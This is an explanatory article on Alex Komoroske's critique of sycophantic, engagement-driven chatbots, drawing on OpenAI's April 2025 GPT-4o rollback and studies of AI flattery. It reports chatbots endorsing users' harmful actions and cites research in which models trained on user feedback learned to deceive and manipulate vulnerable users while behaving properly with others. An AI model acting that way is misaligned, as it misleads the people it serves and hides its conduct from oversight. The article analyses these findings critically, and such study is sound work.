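# Alex Komoroske's critique of engagement-maximizing and sycophantic consumer AI

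## Komoroske's comparison of chatbots with social media feeds

Alex Komoroske is the chief executive and co-founder of Common Tools, a software start-up, and a critic of the way large companies build AI products for the public. He argues, roughly, that a chatbot whose maker profits from holding people's attention will learn to flatter them. In his view, this flattery will repeat the damage that social media feeds did, but in a more intimate way, because a chatbot replies to people and they tell it their secrets.

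Komoroske has worked in the industry that the critique targets. According to Michael Garfield in the podcast episode *AI Doesn't Have To Be This Way feat. Alex Komoroske*, Komoroske spent 13 years at Google, working on the Chrome browser's web platform, search and augmented reality, then led corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe. Steven Levy's profile for WIRED, *It's Time to Save Silicon Valley From Itself* (2025), recounts that Komoroske once praised a project at Google for its benefits to society and was told that anyone who stopped thinking through the implications of their actions would be a vice president by now. Komoroske also has a commercial interest in the criticism, because Common Tools, the company Komoroske founded with Bernhard Seefeld, is developing a private alternative to the big chatbots.

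Most of these views first appear in *Bits and Bobs*, Komoroske's weekly bulleted list of observations, which was still running in June 2026 (*Bits and Bobs 6/15/26*). Many entries are a single line and read more like aphorisms than arguments.

Four terms recur. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Engagement maximization, which Komoroske often calls "engagement-maxing", means designing a product so that people use it more often and for longer. An aggregator is a company that gathers a very large audience in one service and so controls what reaches that audience. Context is all the information an assistant has about a user, including past chats, stored memories and connected data.

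### The argument of the June 2025 essay

The fullest statement is an essay, *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, which the technology news site Techdirt published on 16 June 2025. It answers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had forecast a "gentle singularity" in which AI gradually transforms society for the better. Komoroske shares much of the optimism but objects that Altman left out who will distribute and control the technology. The argument has five steps:

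1. A company that runs a chatbot at great scale is an aggregator, and the aggregator's business model demands engagement.
2. The company therefore builds whatever keeps people coming back, beginning with memory and personalization.
3. An assistant that lives off engagement ends up telling people what they want to hear and not what they need to hear. The essay calls this "sycophantic AI" and considers it inevitable.
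4. The company then steers its users, first toward sponsored content and later toward behavior that benefits the platform.
5. Society ends up where social media left it, which Komoroske describes as "anxious, polarized, and addicted".

All of this is prediction. The essay offers no measurements, and it passes from engagement to flattery in one sentence. What carries the weight is precedent: social media companies had the same incentives, and many of the executives now leading AI companies used to work at them. In a July 2025 interview with Dan Shipper, Every's *He's Building AI for the Person You Want to Become*, Komoroske put it more sharply, saying that former Facebook executives ran three of the four big chatbots. Shared personnel make it likely that AI companies know the old methods. Whether they use them is a separate matter, and when Shipper asked which of OpenAI's decisions pointed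 that way, Komoroske did not name one and answered that engagement maximization is "just the default path". (OpenAI had in fact withdrawn an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model that April.)

That answer is at least consistent with the rest of Komoroske's argument, in which he accuses nobody of bad faith. The essay grants that people at OpenAI "genuinely want to build beneficial AI" and blames the structure they work in. Komoroske told Shipper that anyone in Altman's position would sensibly do the same as Altman. A short entry on slippery slopes in *Bits and Bobs 7/7/25* describes how decent people can end up making a bad product. No single step is very bad, and the ordinary noise of decision-making hides the overall direction. But what Komoroske calls "the gravity of incentives" biases every step the same way, and over enough steps that bias determines the outcome. This is a reasonable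 account of how a company could drift, but it makes the claim hard to test from outside, since any one product decision will look innocent whether or not the drift is real.

A week earlier, Komoroske had made the same point with a standard AI safety example, a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In *Bits and Bobs 6/30/25*, he calls "the engagement-maxing CEO" the paperclip monster and the corporation the original runaway AI. He locates the danger in the company's single-minded goal rather than in the CEO personally.

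The essay concedes that a few companies may inevitably own advanced models, because training them takes so much capital. Komoroske accepts this, but sees the danger in bundling those models with central storage of everyone's context, so that users who leave a provider lose their history. If a model stores no context and has competitors, its owner has little power over users, because they can switch. In a Bluesky post on the day of publication, which the website BMann Consulting quotes, Komoroske wrote that AI could turn out like electricity or like social media, and that the outcome "depends on who owns your context".

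### Why a chatbot might be worse than a feed

Komoroske expects chatbots to be worse than feeds, for several reasons given in notes and interviews from that summer. One is that a chatbot converses. Media scholars use "parasocial" to describe the one-sided attachment a viewer forms to a television host who does not know the viewer exists. *Bits and Bobs 6/30/25* argues that the word does not cover the relationship AI has created, which is interactive, feels personal and flatters the user, but still runs one way. Komoroske calls it "sycosocial", from "sycophantic" and "parasocial". The entry describes an eager servant who supplies "emotional junk food" and quietly works to raise a corporation's engagement metrics.

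The same servant "knows your deepest secrets". A feed infers people's troubles from what they linger on, whereas people tell a chatbot about them directly. The Next Web (2026) reported that 23 percent of people under 30 say they have confided in a chatbot before telling a person.

A chatbot can also fit its message to one reader. A feed can choose only among existing posts, most of them written for many readers, while the large language model behind a chatbot can write a new message for one person. Komoroske told Shipper that such models can translate anything into anything, which includes working out "exactly how to land a particular message" with a particular person. Combined with the secrets, this ability lets the provider persuade people more effectively than any feed could. This is the strongest of the three reasons, though it concerns what a chatbot could do to people and doesn't show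 that any company has made one do it.

Komoroske condensed this argument into slides for the opening talk at O'Reilly's AI Codecon in September 2025, which has the same title as the essay. One group of slides puts "Junk Food" and "Regret" beside "Hyper-scale" and "Engagement maxing"; the next combines "sycophantic" and "parasocial" into "sycosocial". Komoroske explained the regret in a message to subscribers that October announcing *The Resonant Computing Manifesto*: "Hollow things leave you feeling regret", while resonant things leave people nourished. By that standard, a product should be judged by how people feel about it afterwards, which a company cannot learn by counting minutes and visits. In *Bits and Bobs 1/12/26*, published in January 2026, Komoroske wrote of loving language models but hating chatbots, calling the latter "Corporations pretending to be our friends."

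### Where the comparison strains

A feed ranks what other people post. Much of the harm that critics attribute to feeds depends on those people learning that outrage spreads and posting more of it, which the ranking rewards again. A chatbot has no posters competing for reach, so there is no obvious reason for it to encourage outrage in the same way. If it polarizes people, it will more likely do so by agreeing with each of them separately. Facebook could say that its users wrote the posts, but a chatbot company can't make that excuse because its model composes every reply. The company can also retrain the model, which gives it more control over flattery than a feed's operator ever had over the people who posted.

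Shipper raised another difference in the Every interview. Feeds learn from what people click on and dwell on, and so serve up the equivalent of car crashes, whereas a chatbot can learn what people say they want. For this reason, Shipper found ChatGPT more helpful and more enlightening than Facebook's algorithm. Komoroske largely agreed about the technology's potential but differed over what companies will do with it. Komoroske thought language models could serve people's intentions and might even bring "a new era of human flourishing", but only if the industry chooses to build them for that, which would go against its habits.

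Payment is the more serious difficulty for the comparison. Feeds are free and earn their money from advertisers, so they earn more when people scroll for longer. Many chatbot users pay a subscription, which is the same for ten minutes a month as for ten hours. Long conversations use more computing power, so on a flat fee the heaviest users are the least profitable. Komoroske replies that payment is "necessary, but not sufficient", because ChatGPT's makers follow the engagement playbook even with paying customers. He asserts this without supporting it, but a similar argument is stronger. A subscription business depends on renewals, and people renew what they like using. If they like flattery, the company has a reason to supply it even if it ignores how long they spend chatting. The argument then depends on whether people do prefer a flattering chatbot, and on how using one affects them.

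### What three weeks of flattery did

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five preregistered experiments with 3,075 participants between January and April 2026, filing their plans for each before collecting data. Every chatbot ran on the same November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version had instructions to agree with and support the user's views. A neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any remaining validation. Some experiments added a challenging version that offered counterarguments. All versions had the same instructions on tone and format.

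The researchers first asked 228 people what support they look for when they need advice. People wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet when another 391 people discussed a real problem with a chatbot, those who got the sycophantic version rated it much higher on both kinds of support than those who got the neutral version (d = 0.54 and 0.73). Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two versions did not differ on practical information. In the third experiment, with 592 people, participants who had a single sycophantic conversation expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26).

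Finally, 500 people each held three short conversations, one with each version, under neutral labels and in random order, and then picked the one they would most want to continue. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. This is the best support in the study for Komoroske's argument that pursuing engagement leads to flattery, and it applies to subscription services as well as free ones. However, a choice made after three exchanges with each version may not reflect what people would prefer after months of use.

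The longest experiment followed 1,364 American adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, while a control group had none. The comparison between the sycophantic and neutral versions came out like this:

| Outcome | Sycophantic version against neutral version | Cohen's d |
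|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 |
| How much more understood participants felt by people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
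| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

These effects are small. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small shifts add up across hundreds of millions of users, which is fair if the shifts last, but three weeks is too short to show whether they do. Participants saw their friends and families as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less, and the statistical analysis links the drop to how close the chatbot came to matching the people in their lives. The effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, so they are not limited to lonely people.

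The experiment fits Komoroske's idea of a "sycosocial" relationship, a one-way relationship that competes with real ones, fairly well. His junk food comparison partly fits, because participants felt better after the sycophantic conversations but the researchers found none of the later benefits that human support usually brings. Regret fits less well, because participants kept rating the flattering version as more helpful across sessions. The three versions also did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being, so the experiment does not support the "anxious" part of the comparison with social media.

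Some of the study's design choices made an effect easier to find. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering, or had already done, something unwise, since that is where empty agreement does the most harm. They also told the model to be sycophantic instead of using an unmodified commercial chatbot. Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, urges readers of such studies to ask "Compared to what?" This study compared the sycophantic chatbot with a carefully neutral one. The control group, which had no chatbot, completed only the opening and closing surveys, so it provides no baseline for the weekly question about whom to turn to for advice.

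The experiment also leaves out the business model, because the flattery came from the researchers' own instructions and no company's revenue depended on it. But it bears directly on Komoroske's concession about central models, because participants felt more understood by the sycophantic version as the weeks went on, even though the software wiped the chat history after every conversation. Memory may well make things worse, as Ibrahim and colleagues expect, but a model can flatter without it. If the flattery comes from how companies train their models, giving people ownership of their context would not remove it.

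## How training on approval produces flattery

A language model begins as software that continues text. The first round of training, on an enormous quantity of writing, gives it no settled manner toward the person using it. The manner comes later, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model to imitate ideal replies, which people or existing models have written. They then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error:

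1. The model receives a prompt and writes replies to it.
2. Each reply gets a score, known as a reward. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's published rules and whether users like it.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often and low-scoring ones less often.
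4. The cycle repeats over a very large number of prompts.

When people's ratings supply part of the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

If people tend to score pleasing replies above frank ones, their ratings train the model to flatter, even though flattery isn't an explicit part of any of these steps. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time, usually before the person has acted on the advice. For example, someone told that their business plan is brilliant can give a thumbs-up immediately, but the plan may take a year to fail, when nobody is asking them to rate the reply anymore.

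Even a small weight on user approval can lead training to reward flattery. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a restaurant. A frank reply points out that the budget leaves out rent, while a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main signal, which represents accuracy and good advice, scores the frank reply higher, but the thumbs-up signal scores it lower. If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w*, the combined reward is (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × thumbs-up signal.

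| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Reward at *w* = 0.2 | Reward at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

With no thumbs-up signal, the frank reply scores 0.20 higher than the flattering one. Giving the signal a weight of 0.2 reduces that lead to 0.06, and at any weight above roughly 0.29 the flattering reply scores higher. Its lead at 0.3 is only 0.01, but training repeats the comparison many times and pushes the model toward flattery each time.

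The example also shows how engineers could miss the problem. If they tested the thumbs-up signal at a weight of 0.2, they would see the frank reply still ahead and might reasonably call the change harmless. Suppose a second, unrelated change then adds 0.07 to the score of flattering replies. That change alone would also leave the frank reply ahead, but the two together would put the flattering reply first.

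### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened to ChatGPT. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not working as intended. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

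The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company did not publish how much weight each signal had, so outsiders cannot tell how much the buttons contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI optimized for immediate gratification. That describes the effect well enough, but OpenAI attributes it to signals that combined badly and mentions no decision to make the model more flattering.

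Before launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results with the old one. The results, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, looked good. This is hardly surprising, since the tests measured the same kind of approval that had helped to distort the model. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand had said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, even though staff had discussed the risk and its published rules discouraged the behavior. The company launched the model because it gave the test results more weight than the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

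This is decent evidence for Komoroske's view that a company can drift into flattery without anyone intending it. The rollback is evidence against that view, at least for flattery this obvious, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though its test users had liked it. But users noticed this version because its flattery was excessive, and a milder one might have stayed. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw the problem as industry-wide and thought fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, likewise argued that the episode was far from just a training-method problem.

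OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some models first with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates. In the post, OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to recognize how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

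### What Komoroske made of it

Komoroske's notes came out three days after OpenAI's explanation and agree with it on the immediate cause. *Bits and Bobs 5/5/25* (2025) blames the problem partly on "an over-reliance on thumbs-up responses", which naturally lean toward sycophantic answers. Komoroske adds a commercial cause, describing engagement maximization as a "gravity well" that almost every large consumer business tends to fall into. He also quotes an unnamed critic who told OpenAI that sycophancy was good for its business.

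Komoroske's notes describe sycophancy as something users "want but don't want to want". A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that they didn't. Similarly, a person can enjoy a chatbot's praise while preferring, on reflection, an adviser who tells them the truth. A thumbs-up button measures the enjoyment but can't record that preference. Elsewhere in the notes, Komoroske observes that people "focus on the things that are easiest to measure", which fairly describes what OpenAI did that April.

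Komoroske also doubts that users can fix the problem by asking for honesty. If someone tells a model to challenge their assumptions and help them grow, the model only has to make them feel that they are growing. Real growth can be painful, so he expects most people to prefer the feeling. At the extreme, he warns, a model might agree with the delusions of someone having a psychotic break. He offers no evidence for either prediction, but the first follows from the training method. If users reward replies that feel challenging, training will produce such replies, whether or not they are useful.

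One piece of evidence in the notes does not hold up. Komoroske quotes a tweet about an early plan to let users see and edit the profiles a chatbot's memory had built of them. People were "ridiculously sensitive" about entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. In Komoroske's version, the tweet ends, "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF." He attributes it to someone who worked on ChatGPT's memory feature and takes it as proof that OpenAI hid what it knew because people disliked it. But Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, had posted the same words on 29 April, without the last sentence, and credited them to Mikhail Parakhin "talking about Bing", the Microsoft search engine Parakhin used to run.

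If Willison is right, the remark doesn't explain why ChatGPT's memory works as it does. It still suggests that another company faced the same pressure, since users disliked a frank description of themselves and the company hid it from them. OpenAI is the better source on ChatGPT itself. It reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### Is engagement the cause?

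The April incident shows that rewarding approval can produce flattery. Komoroske goes further, claiming that companies reward approval to keep people engaged, and that their funding therefore decides the outcome. But approval and engagement are different targets, since a thumbs-up on a two-line answer counts as approval even if the user then closes the app for a week.

Training a language model on user approval can teach it to manipulate people even without an advertiser or revenue target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an ICLR 2025 paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to win good ratings. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an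 average across all users would have hidden the problem. Safety training and automatic filtering helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often this happens with real ones.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at models that the public actually uses. They gave 11 of them three sets of prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

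- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 percent more than humans did. The human rate was 39 percent.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The researchers had picked posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, so the human rate was zero by design.
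- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47 percent of the time.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did. This matches the average of the three results, so it seems to mean 49 percentage points, a much larger gap than a 49 percent relative increase. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier (2026) highlights a reply to a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

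The study bears on Komoroske's argument because seven of the eleven models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own machines. Those seven came from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the other four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company earns nothing from the time people spend with a copy it doesn't host, yet flattery was widespread across the whole group. This weakens the idea that flattery depends on engagement revenue. It doesn't rule out commercial pressure, because some of the companies behind the open-weight models also run chatbots, and all of them want people to prefer their models. According to WYSU (2026), Ahmed, a University of Toronto researcher who was not involved in the study, said that developers do not necessarily set out to make AI systems sycophantic.

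Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to test how flattery affects those who receive it. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The endorsing model was about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems. Compared with the other group, its users felt 25 percent more in the right afterwards and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

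That last figure links flattery to engagement. Cheng and colleagues write that "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement", and they conclude that developers have little reason to remove it. However, their evidence for engagement is what people said they would do after one session, and they did not track whether people returned. The comparison also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, so some of the 13 percent may reflect dislike of a chatbot that criticized them. How much harm the flattery does is also uncertain. The study tested chatbots from mid-2025, as Tappin notes, and it did not compare them with the friends people might otherwise have asked, who may also take someone's side after hearing only that person's account of a quarrel.

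Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, and Schneier points out that they found the two kinds of reply equally neutral. This helps explain why gross flattery might hurt a product in the market while ordinary flattery does not. Users complained about the April version of GPT-4o because they could see that it was flattering them, but they are unlikely to complain about flattery they mistake for balance.

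### Claude and OpenAI's denial

Claude offers a rough comparison because its developer, Anthropic, has earned its income mostly from business customers and subscriptions rather than advertising. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people wanted guidance, and Willison (2026) quotes the results from the company's report, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

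The 9 percent figure can't be compared directly with the figures of roughly 50 percent from Cheng and colleagues, so the gap doesn't show that Claude's funding makes it more honest. Anthropic was grading its own model on ordinary conversations, many of which may have given Claude nothing to object to. Cheng and colleagues used many prompts in which the user was plainly in the wrong, and Claude was among the models they tested. The variation by topic is more informative. Claude flatters far more on some subjects than on others, and funding cannot explain this because Anthropic's business model is the same whether a user asks about a career or about God. The likelier causes are what the model learned in training and how hard it is to contradict someone about their faith or about a partner who isn't there to reply.

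Komoroske could accept all of this, since he does not think that payment alone puts an assistant on the user's side. The example of Claude is evidence only against the simple claim that engagement funding causes flattery and other funding avoids it. The more modest claim that training on approval causes the flattery, and the business model affects how hard a company works to remove it, could still be true.

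OpenAI denies that it has the incentives Komoroske describes. In August 2025 it said that it optimizes ChatGPT to help people thrive, not to maximize engagement. Nick Turley, who led the ChatGPT product, has argued that a subscription business gains nothing from extra time in the app and so has no reason to tell users what they want to hear. That conclusion doesn't follow, because flattery could still help keep subscribers, given that people say they would return to a chatbot that agrees with them.

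OpenAI's denial could be narrowly true without resolving Komoroske's worry, because the company might keep time spent out of the training reward and still let usage decide which version of a model it releases. Its account of the April incident lists "usage patterns" among the results it considers before a launch. To verify the denial, an outsider would need to see which signals go into the reward and at what weights, which measures count in launch decisions, and what targets the product teams have to meet. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of model behavior before release. Researchers could already run the same prompts on each new version of ChatGPT, which would show whether it is becoming less sycophantic but not why. Better evidence would be a record showing that OpenAI held back a model for being too flattering even though users liked it in A/B tests, as the company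 promised in May 2025 to do.

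## Memory, advertising and whose interests the assistant serves

A model trained on user approval flatters everyone in much the same way. Komoroske worries more when the provider also keeps a record of each user. He writes in the Techdirt essay that "Whoever controls your context controls you", and he explains why in several of his weekly notes.

### From memory to dossier

An assistant gives better help if it knows the user's context, such as the fact that they are about to quit their job. But in *Bits and Bobs 5/5/25*, Komoroske calls that context a dossier when someone other than the user holds it, and describes a dossier as "not for you" but "about you". The information may be the same in both cases, but different people can read it, correct it and decide how to use it.

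Komoroske argues that without memory, users only have to worry about the model's general bias, which is the same for everyone, and what they typed in the current conversation. With memory, the system can carry information about a person from one conversation to the next, including goals for what that person should do. If the record is hidden, the person can't tell which parts of it shaped an answer.

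This is a good argument. It also implies that memory makes a provider harder to check while giving it more information about each user, though Komoroske doesn't draw this out. Researchers can find a bias that affects everyone by sending the same prompts to a chatbot from outside, as Cheng and colleagues did, but they can't find one that depends on a person's chat history unless that person shares it.

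ChatGPT's record of a user was partly visible. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats, a feature it offered first to paying users. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, used the word "dossier", as Komoroske did. When Willison asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, a Californian town he had mentioned in an earlier chat. He also found a prompt that made ChatGPT print its summary of him. Most users will never learn such a prompt, though, and printing the summary does not by itself let them correct it.

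Memory can also make answers worse without anyone intending it. Komoroske complains in *Bits and Bobs 2/16/26* (2026) of asking a chatbot a business question and finding his child's name in the answer. People behave differently at work and at home, and a single memory merges the two. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) raises the more serious possibility that people end up "insulated from the truth by the very tools they use to seek it".

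People other than the provider may also want a stored record. When a judge ordered OpenAI to retain its chat logs, Komoroske asked readers of *Bits and Bobs 6/9/25* (2025) to imagine that the company didn't have any. He thinks an aggregator can't choose to keep no logs, because its business depends on them.

### The cost of leaving

In the same June note, Komoroske predicts that tying memory to one company's model will make it "harder and harder for other experiences to compete". He explained why in *Bits and Bobs 1/19/26* (2026), using what he calls the switch cost floor. If moving to a rival and teaching it everything again would take someone ten hours, any annoyance that bothers them less than ten hours' work won't make them leave, so the provider has little reason to fix it. Komoroske compares this to government paperwork, since nobody changes citizenship over a confusing form. He was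 writing about neglect, but the reasoning also applies to advertising. Users will put up with more ads as the assistant's memory grows, because they would lose more by leaving.

It is unclear how hard it is for users to leave a chatbot that remembers them. A chatbot's memory of someone is mostly text, which is easy to move. Anthropic lets people import memories from other assistants into Claude, and anyone can ask a chatbot to write down what it knows about them and paste the result elsewhere. Komoroske answers in the essay that "The ability to export isn't enough", because ownership also means that no one else can see the data. This is a reasonable privacy concern, since the old provider may keep its copy, but it is much weaker evidence that users are trapped.

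### Whose goal the personalization serves

An assistant that knows its user well but answers to someone else is a double agent, appearing to work for the user while serving its provider. Komoroske made this point in February 2026, writing that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run for themselves, gives people their own assistants, while companies "just loan you out their assistants". The two kinds of assistant look similar until the company's interests conflict with the user's.

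Economists call this divided loyalty a principal–agent problem, and it is much older than AI. A financial adviser who earns commission has it too. Komoroske doesn't think the problem can disappear completely, at least for an assistant with a character of its own. He wrote in June 2025 that anything with its own perspective on the world will differ from its user somewhere.

Komoroske's *Bits and Bobs 12/15/25* (2025) proposes a test for telling good personalization from bad. Intrinsic personalization, which he calls empowering, adapts a product to the user's goal. Extrinsic personalization, which he calls manipulation, adapts it so that the user responds in a way that serves the provider's goal. For example, a user tells an assistant that they are trying to drink less, and later asks it for a restaurant for Friday. Leaving out the wine bars would be an intrinsic use of that memory. Suggesting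 a wine bar because it pays for referrals and this user tends to give in on Fridays would be an extrinsic use of the same memory. The test therefore doesn't depend on how much the assistant knows.

It is harder to apply when goals overlap. If a keen hiker sees an ad for boots and is glad to have found them, the ad has served the hiker, the shop and the platform. Komoroske had granted in June that advertising helps people "know about things they need", though he thought the balance favored the advertiser. Calling every extrinsic case manipulation also goes too far. A shop that puts its most profitable shoes in the window is pursuing its own goal, but customers can see what it is doing.

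A stricter version of the test would keep the user's context fixed, remove the provider's financial interest and see whether the answer changes. Any change would be the extrinsic part. The provider could run this experiment on its own system, but outsiders can only approximate it.

### The prediction and the arrival of ads

The June 2025 essay predicted three stages: memory, then subtle steering toward sponsored content, then nudges too slight for users to notice. The first stage hardly counts as a prediction, because OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory two months earlier.

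The second stage rests on Komoroske's account, given in May, of how aggregators make money. An aggregator first captures demand by becoming the place where people go when they want something. It then charges advertisers to steer that demand toward them. Since the ads run inside its own product, it pays nobody for the space, and its profit margins are very high. His small-scale example is Instacart, the grocery delivery company.

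Other companies put ads in AI products before OpenAI did. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something*, an essay from January 2026, lists Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Microsoft started in 2023, when its chatbot remembered very little about its users, so a chatbot doesn't need much memory to carry ads.

Meta went furthest in using what people tell a chatbot. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about some sensitive subjects, including religion, health and politics, to target ads. The policy initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.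 Elsewhere, people could opt out only by not using Meta AI. This is extrinsic personalization by Komoroske's test, since people talk to the chatbot for their own reasons and Meta uses what they say to sell advertising. But the ads appear in the feed, and the policy is not evidence that Meta AI's replies favor advertisers.

OpenAI followed on 16 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, Olson (2026) recalls that Sam Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, and attributes the change to financial pressure, since the company burned through about $8 billion in 2025. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, tests began in the United States on 9 February for logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March. OpenAI chose each ad based on the current conversation and, unless the user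 had turned personalization off, on past chats and earlier responses to ads. To that extent, the first stage fed the second, as Komoroske expected.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT more widely in May, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reported in *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). In about two weeks of data from July, the agency found that a significantly larger share of responses carried ads and that a wider set of brands was buying them. Stratechery judges in its collection *Digital Assistants* that ChatGPT's ads "are working" and that they solve Amazon's biggest problem with chatbots. Google updated its privacy policy in October, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that people who use personalized AI features in Search or Gemini may get ads targeted with data from connected services, including Gmail and Photos.

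### OpenAI's case and Hitzig's objection

OpenAI's first argument is that revenue from ads lets more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay" (OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison, 2026). This argument deserves some weight, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and without ads they might get a weaker model or fewer messages. Komoroske would prefer that people pay for their own assistant, which is less attractive to those who can't afford one.

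The company also published principles to protect users. It promised that:

- ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and would always be separate and clearly labeled
- advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would never sell them users' data
- users could turn off ad personalization, and there would always be some way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan
- OpenAI would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and would put users' trust ahead of revenue.

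During the tests it also kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. Free users could refuse ads if they accepted fewer messages a day. Go subscribers pay $8 a month in the United States and still see ads, which fits Komoroske's view that payment alone is not enough.

Komoroske began his response to the announcement with "Shocker!" He wrote that an ad in a search engine is very different from a close friend who knows everything about someone, argues very persuasively and has a reason to sell them things. He called good advertising in a chatbot "a tightrope walk across an alligator pit in a hurricane", without ruling it out, and doubted that OpenAI had the culture or the incentives to manage it. When OpenAI emailed him in February about privacy policy changes that turned out to concern ads, he remarked that such updates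 only ever move against the consumer.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, made a more careful case. She resigned on the day the tests began and explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* Komoroske listed the essay in that month's notes without comment. Hitzig does not consider ads immoral and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worries about later versions. She argues that a company that depends on advertising revenue has a strong incentive to override its own rules. Facebook promised early on that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, and those promises eroded.

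Hitzig also thinks ChatGPT's users have more to lose. They have told it about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Advertising based on these conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She suggested paying for free access out of profits from business customers, or giving an independent body binding authority over how the company uses conversations in advertising.

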